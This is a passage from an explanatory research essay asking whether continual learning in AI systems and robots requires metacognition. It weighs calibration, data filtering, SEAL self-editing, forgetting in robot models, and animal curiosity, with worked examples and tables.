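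Both remedies need correct answers for as long as the learner keeps learning, as does Yuan and colleagues' robot system. Random checks could supply them. If 85% of a learner's confident answers are right, checking 100 of them at random will usually give an estimate within about 7 percentage points of that figure. This is precise enough to detect a fall from 95% to 85%, but not one from 88%. Each update would require another 100 checks, unless accuracy changes slowly enough to combine results across several updates.

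The rate at which calibration decays over many updates is uncertain. The evidence comes mostly from image classifiers or from a single training run, but a deployed language model might be updated hundreds of times.

### How accurate does self-assessment need to be?

A learner that checks the answers it doubts will find more errors than one that checks at random, even if its doubts are only slightly better than chance. In the example with 1,000 answers, 20% of all answers were wrong, compared with 40% of the doubtful ones. Any error rate above 20% among the doubtful answers would have made checking them better than checking at random, if estimating doubt took no effort and all errors were equally useful to correct.

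In practice, neither condition is likely to hold. Let $e$ be the error rate among all answers and $q$ the error rate among those the learner chooses to check. If estimating its confidence uses a fraction $c$ of the budget, and correcting an error teaches it $g_q$ on average when it chooses the question and $g_e$ when the choice is random, self-assessment beats random choice only if

$$(1-c)\,q\,g_q > e\,g_e$$

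If all errors are equally instructive, a learner with $e = 20\%$ and $q = 40\%$ can use up to half its budget on self-assessment and at least break even. If the errors it picks are half as instructive as random ones, it breaks even only when self-assessment uses none of the budget. If it can't learn from them at all, as with the models that kept querying writing they couldn't read, no level of accuracy in self-assessment is enough to break even.

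No published experiment seems to have gradually degraded a learner's self-assessment to find the point at which random choice works equally well. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that researchers lack a formal framework for when a model's own labels are reliable. The closest experiment is Wilson and colleagues' reversal of rewards, but it varied the accuracy of the labels rather than the choice of what to label, and measured the direction of an update rather than the final result of training.

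He et al. found that, across seven models, the longer a model could train on its own votes before collapsing, the more it gained from ordinary training with true answers. This is indirect evidence that better self-assessment goes with better learning, but stronger models may be better at both. They also say that measuring the time to collapse requires no true answers, but they define collapse as the point when the accuracy of the model's rewards falls below 1%, which can't be measured without them.

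Researchers could test this directly by replacing a growing share of a learner's confidence scores with random ones. In the example, replacing half of them would reduce the errors found in 100 checks from 40 to about 30, and replacing all of them would reduce it to 20. If producing the scores takes no resources, random noise alone can't make the checks find fewer errors than choosing answers at random, but systematic mistakes can. If the learner tended to give low scores to correct answers and high scores to wrong ones, only 20 of its 200 doubtful answers might be wrong, and 100 checks would find 10 errors. A study that only added noise would therefore underestimate how much harm wrong self-assessment can do.

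## Can a system keep learning efficiently without metacognition?

Self-assessment uses resources and can mislead a learner, so a developer might reasonably prefer to do without it. There are four arguments that a system could still learn efficiently: ordinary training may already concentrate on errors, people or fixed rules may be able to choose what the system learns, forgetting may be the harder problem, and animals may seek information without assessing their own minds.

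### Learning from errors alone

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. If a model gives the right answer probability $p$, its loss is $-\log p$, and training pushes up the score $z$ behind that answer in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

Training pushes the model toward the correct answer with a strength of 0.01 if the model already gave that answer a 99% probability, and 0.9 if it gave it 10%. A model that trains on a random sample therefore changes mostly where it was wrong, without any advance estimate of where that would be. This works well for predicting text, because the next word is the right answer and nobody has to label it.

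But gradient descent can compute an update only after it has the right answer. In the glaze problem, the passive learner fired 1,000 pots and learned from about 14 of them. Gradient descent would give the other firings almost no weight, but the potter would still have paid for them.

The same problem affects robots that practise by trial and error. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple Recipe Works* that if a robot finds out only whether it succeeded, a longer attempt gives it no more information than a short one. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit on average, and only 0.08 bits if the robot succeeds 99% of the time. Choosing a task that the robot almost always completes therefore limits what it can learn, even before training computes any error.

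A learner also can't tell from its errors on current examples whether it is forgetting abilities that those examples don't use.

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, distinguishes external feedback from the environment from internal feedback, which comes from the mental activity itself. Someone trying to remember a name can sense how slowly it is coming, or how many possible names come to mind, before she finds out whether she is right. According to Proust, we learn from past results which of these cues predict success. Error signals can therefore train a learner's self-assessment, as they did in MAGELLAN, which used an agent's past successes and failures to predict its chances of reaching goals it had never tried.

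### Letting someone else choose

The pretraining of large language models shows how much a system can learn when others choose its material. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers traditionally cleaned web text with hand-written rules and now often use other models to filter it. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, a classifier scored documents by their educational value, which improved results on two standard tests by 12% and 24%. With filtered data from the DCLM project, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 64% on one of those tests using 40% less computing than the previous best. Craw4LLM selects pages before they are downloaded, and achieved over 95% of the performance of ideal selection with 21% of the pages.

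These filters score the text, not the learner's knowledge of it. They show that a strategy can work much better than random choice without using information about the learner's state. But pretraining isn't a good example of *efficient continual* learning, because developers normally do it in one long run and it takes vastly more text than a person needs.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) provides a better test with SEAL, a method for learning how to learn. SEAL gives a language model a short passage and asks it to write out implications of the passage. It fine-tunes the model on these implications, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing the passage again. Training reinforces the kind of writing that led to the best test results. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions.

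| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before reinforcement | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own implications, after reinforcement | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model receives only the passage and never estimates its own knowledge. It learns to write good lessons only from measured results. Zweiger and colleagues consider this more promising than having models reward themselves, because self-reward is limited by the model's own judgement.

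GPT-4.1 wrote lessons for single passages that were almost as good as the smaller model's own, without any information about that model. With 200 passages, the smaller model's own implications worked better than GPT-4.1's, even before reinforcement. Perhaps a model learns better from lessons in its own words, but the two sets of implications could also have differed in other ways.

In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned to choose how to train itself on visual puzzles, including how to vary the examples and what learning rate to use. It then made five attempts at each of eight new puzzles and succeeded in 29 of 40 (72.5%), compared with 20% before it had learned to make these choices. A configuration designed by people did better than the model's own choices, reaching 100%, although Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that were solvable with a good configuration.

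However, SEAL still takes the learner's state into account. The same lesson may help one version of a model and not the next, so Zweiger and colleagues always measure results on the current version and warn that older results can become misleading. Each test takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five sets of implications per passage, require 500 tests, which would take about four to six hours if run one after another. Every passage also needs questions with known answers, which a deployed system would rarely have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own. That would bring back self-assessment, because a model that misunderstood a passage might write questions that rewarded the misunderstanding.

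People also decided what SEAL should learn about. Like SEAL, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) fixes the task in advance and lets the model choose only training data and settings, though it notes that a model could in principle modify itself in any way, including by collecting new data.

An outside curator can replace self-assessment as long as it can keep measuring the learner or has a selection of training material that suits learners in general. Both conditions are harder to meet when tasks change and feedback is expensive. Yang and colleagues observe that hand-written filters take a lot of expertise to design and can't adapt to a model's later needs. They also expect expert feedback to become less informative as models approach the experts' level.

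### Forgetting as the real bottleneck

A third argument is that continual learners mainly need to stop forgetting, and that choosing well what to learn is secondary. The best evidence for this comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained vision-language-action (VLA) robot models in simulation on one task after another, without data from earlier tasks or any method designed to protect old abilities.

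On a set of tasks that test spatial knowledge, average success rose from about 57% to 81%. Forgetting, the drop in success on a task as the model learns later ones, was only 0.3 percentage points. On two other sets of tasks, the models ended with average success of 93% and 90%, and forgetting was at most 1 point. The model trained on the spatial tasks also improved on tasks it hadn't practised, and another run with 30 tasks showed little forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation reached only 66% on the spatial tasks because its penalty restricted learning too much.

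The method has three ingredients. One is on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own current attempts. Another is a large pretrained model. The third is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a change $BA$ to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the model learns about 260,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Hu and colleagues removed each component in turn.

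| Training on the spatial tasks | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 81.2% | 0.3 points |
| Worked examples instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 points |
| A small model with 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 points |
| No LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points |

Reinforcement learning helps because it can only reward movements that the model actually makes. If the model gives a movement a 0.1% chance, it will make that movement about once in 1,000 attempts, so it changes gradually from what it already does. Training on a worked example containing that movement would raise its probability immediately.

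A large model helps because changes for a new task overlap less with the weights that matter for old tasks. Hu and colleagues estimated this overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

LoRA's benefit is harder to explain. When Hu and colleagues raised its rank to 512, the changes to the model were on average about as complex as in ordinary training, but the model still lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. They suggest that LoRA prevents extreme changes in a few layers of the network.

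Hu and colleagues' models acquired new abilities and kept old ones without estimating what they knew or what they were about to forget. That is close to a counterexample to the strongest claim, that continual learning requires self-assessment. RECALL's robots also kept their old abilities, through replay, without estimating what was at risk. But Hu and colleagues' models were already fairly good at the tasks, and reinforcement learning needs some initial success to build on. The tasks also all involved moving objects with a robot arm.

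The results are also weaker evidence about efficiency, because the experiments used about 50,000 practice attempts. At a minute each, those would take a real robot five weeks without stopping.

People set the tasks, their order and the rewards. The order hardly mattered, since three other orders of the spatial tasks gave final success rates between 80% and 81%. But training on all the tasks at once reached 86%. Hu and colleagues closed this gap by doubling the practice on the weakest task, and they did the same in two other settings. They had identified the weakest tasks by measuring performance, so the researchers did the monitoring and control.

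Recent work with replay also suggests that choosing which examples to train on isn't always the main problem. In *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught a vision-language-action model five tasks in sequence on real robots, drawing about a fifth of the training examples from a small memory of earlier tasks. They kept this replay method fixed and varied only how they converted movements into numbers. On a scale based on a task that turns a joint by up to 10 degrees, 0.5 means 5 degrees, but on one based on turns of up to 40 degrees, it means 20. If the scale changes between tasks, an old example can produce the wrong movement.

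The method that performed best in all four task sequences set the scale once, from eight recordings that covered the movements people expected the robot to need. Karli and Fitzgerald's results also depended heavily on the scale, so a technical setting like this can matter as much as choosing good demonstrations.

Even a learner that forgets nothing has to decide what to learn next. Solving forgetting probably makes that decision more important, because a system that can learn thousands of things in sequence without forgetting will have many more things it could learn than it has time for.

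### Curiosity without self-knowledge

If a monkey sees someone hide food in one of two places but can't see which, it will look before choosing. *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) rejects the explanation that the monkey knows it doesn't know. The paper reserves the word "metacognition" for processes that represent other mental processes. Controlling a process isn't enough, since attention controls perception and nobody considers attention metacognitive.

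They explain the monkey's search by a *first-order questioning attitude*. It is first-order because it is about the world, not the monkey's mind. It works somewhat like a desire, but its content is a question, such as "where the food is". When the monkey fails to retrieve the location from memory, the failure triggers the question without the monkey representing its own ignorance. The question then motivates the search until the monkey finds the food.

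Carruthers and Williams give a similar account of experiments in which animals can skip difficult trials. Macaques skip more often as the trials get harder, but capuchin monkeys usually didn't until the number of options rose from two to six, which cut the chance of a lucky guess from 50% to below 20%. This suggests the animals were weighing the risk of failure. Nicholson and colleagues tested people on a similar skipping task and found that their performance was almost uncorrelated with how well they judged their confidence. Carruthers and Williams conclude that skipping probably doesn't use metacognition.

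In *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, Goupil (2025) summarizes a reply that she and Joëlle Proust published in 2023. They argue that curiosity depends on monitoring what information one needs and how likely one is to find it by exploring nearby. This monitoring produces a feeling that guides behaviour, without requiring a concept of knowledge or of one's own mind.

Predicting whether exploration will help is important for efficient learning because it keeps a learner from getting stuck on unpredictable noise, as in the noisy-TV problem. But first-order curiosity, which doesn't require metacognition, might also keep a learner away from such noise. Carruthers and Williams cite evidence that seven-month-old infants prefer things that are neither familiar nor too complex. They interpret this preference as a search for questions that the infants can answer.

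The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "metacognition", since both sides can cite similar evidence. Proust describes an experiment in which children aged three and a half rated their confidence by choosing among smiley faces. Their choices didn't distinguish answers they remembered from answers they didn't, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they were right. She takes this as evidence for two kinds of metacognition, one of which works without concepts. Carruthers and Williams take a similar split in adults as evidence that only the explicit kind is metacognition.

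*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* narrows the disagreement further. It builds on Carruthers's earlier work but drops the idea that curiosity contains a question. It draws on models in which evidence for each possible answer builds up in the brain until one answer reaches a threshold. The paper favors a version with a separate signal for ignorance, which competes with the possible answers, because curiosity often starts almost immediately. If curiosity began simply because no answer had reached the threshold, it could start only after some time limit. The paper accepts that the signal represents ignorance and is metacognitive, but only "innocently so", because the signal needs no model of a mind and has just one job.

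### Does an added detector count?

INSIGHT, the separate detector in Karli and Fitzgerald's experiments, resembles this ignorance signal. Its flags are correct only if the robot needs help, so it represents something about the robot's abilities, even though it has no concept of knowledge. Being separate doesn't disqualify it, since the ignorance signal in the brain would be separate too.

Whether the detector stays accurate as the robot learns matters more. If engineers train a detector only once, it may keep flagging skills that the robot has since mastered. It seems reasonable to call a detector part of the robot's *own* metacognition if it adapts to such changes and influences what the robot learns next. INSIGHT hasn't been shown to adapt in this way, and in those experiments people, rather than the detector, influenced what the robot learned next.

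The answer affects what it would take to refute the claim that efficient learning requires metacognition.

| What counts as metacognition | Examples | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Any measurement of the learner that guides its learning | INSIGHT, SEAL's tests, Atkinson's vocabulary computer | Lessons fixed in advance work about as well |
| An estimate that the learner makes and keeps up to date | MAGELLAN | Outside tests such as SEAL's work about as well |
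| An explicit thought about one's own ignorance | A person who thinks "I don't know this word" | Learners without such thoughts are about as efficient |

The claim that efficient continual learning requires metacognition is easiest to defend on the broadest definition, but that version gives developers the least guidance. They would only have to measure what a model lacks, which they could do with a nightly test. On the second definition, they would have to build something into the model, and anyone defending the claim would have to explain why an outside test wouldn't be enough. The thresholds for glazes, for example, support only the broad version, because an assistant with a notebook could run the search.

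### When self-assessment should matter most

The time it takes to give feedback makes a large difference. Suppose a household robot lacks 10 of 100 skills, and its owner wants to teach it eight of them. Each demonstration takes her 10 minutes. The robot has low confidence in 20 skills, including eight that it lacks. The table shows how long the teaching would take her on average, assuming that one test is enough to show whether the robot has a skill.

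| How she chooses demonstrations | If a test takes 5 minutes | If a test takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 735 minutes | 735 minutes |
| She tests skills in random order and demonstrates the ones that fail | 447 minutes | 117 minutes |
| She demonstrates the 20 skills the robot flags | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |

When tests are slow, relying on the robot's self-assessment saves her more than half the time that testing would take. Testing is better when it is quick, even though it ignores the robot's confidence. It may take almost none of her time in a simulator or on problems that can be checked automatically.

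The robot's knowledge also has to be uneven, since choosing saves very little if it lacks 90 of the 100 skills.

One round of testing by an outside curator can serve many learners. If 1,000 identical robots have the same gaps, the manufacturer can run the 367 minutes of slow tests once, which comes to 22 seconds per robot. Self-assessment matters more for gaps specific to one home, such as not knowing how to use an unusual dishwasher or fold towels the owner's way, because nobody outside the home would test for them.

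Changing tasks also favour self-assessment, because the owner would otherwise have to repeat her tests whenever the robot's work changed. The robot's flags would take her no extra time, but they would have to stay accurate on tasks the robot had never tried, and confidence was less reliable on unfamiliar questions in the language models Yax and colleagues studied. Good self-assessment would therefore be both most useful and hardest to achieve in a robot whose tasks keep changing.
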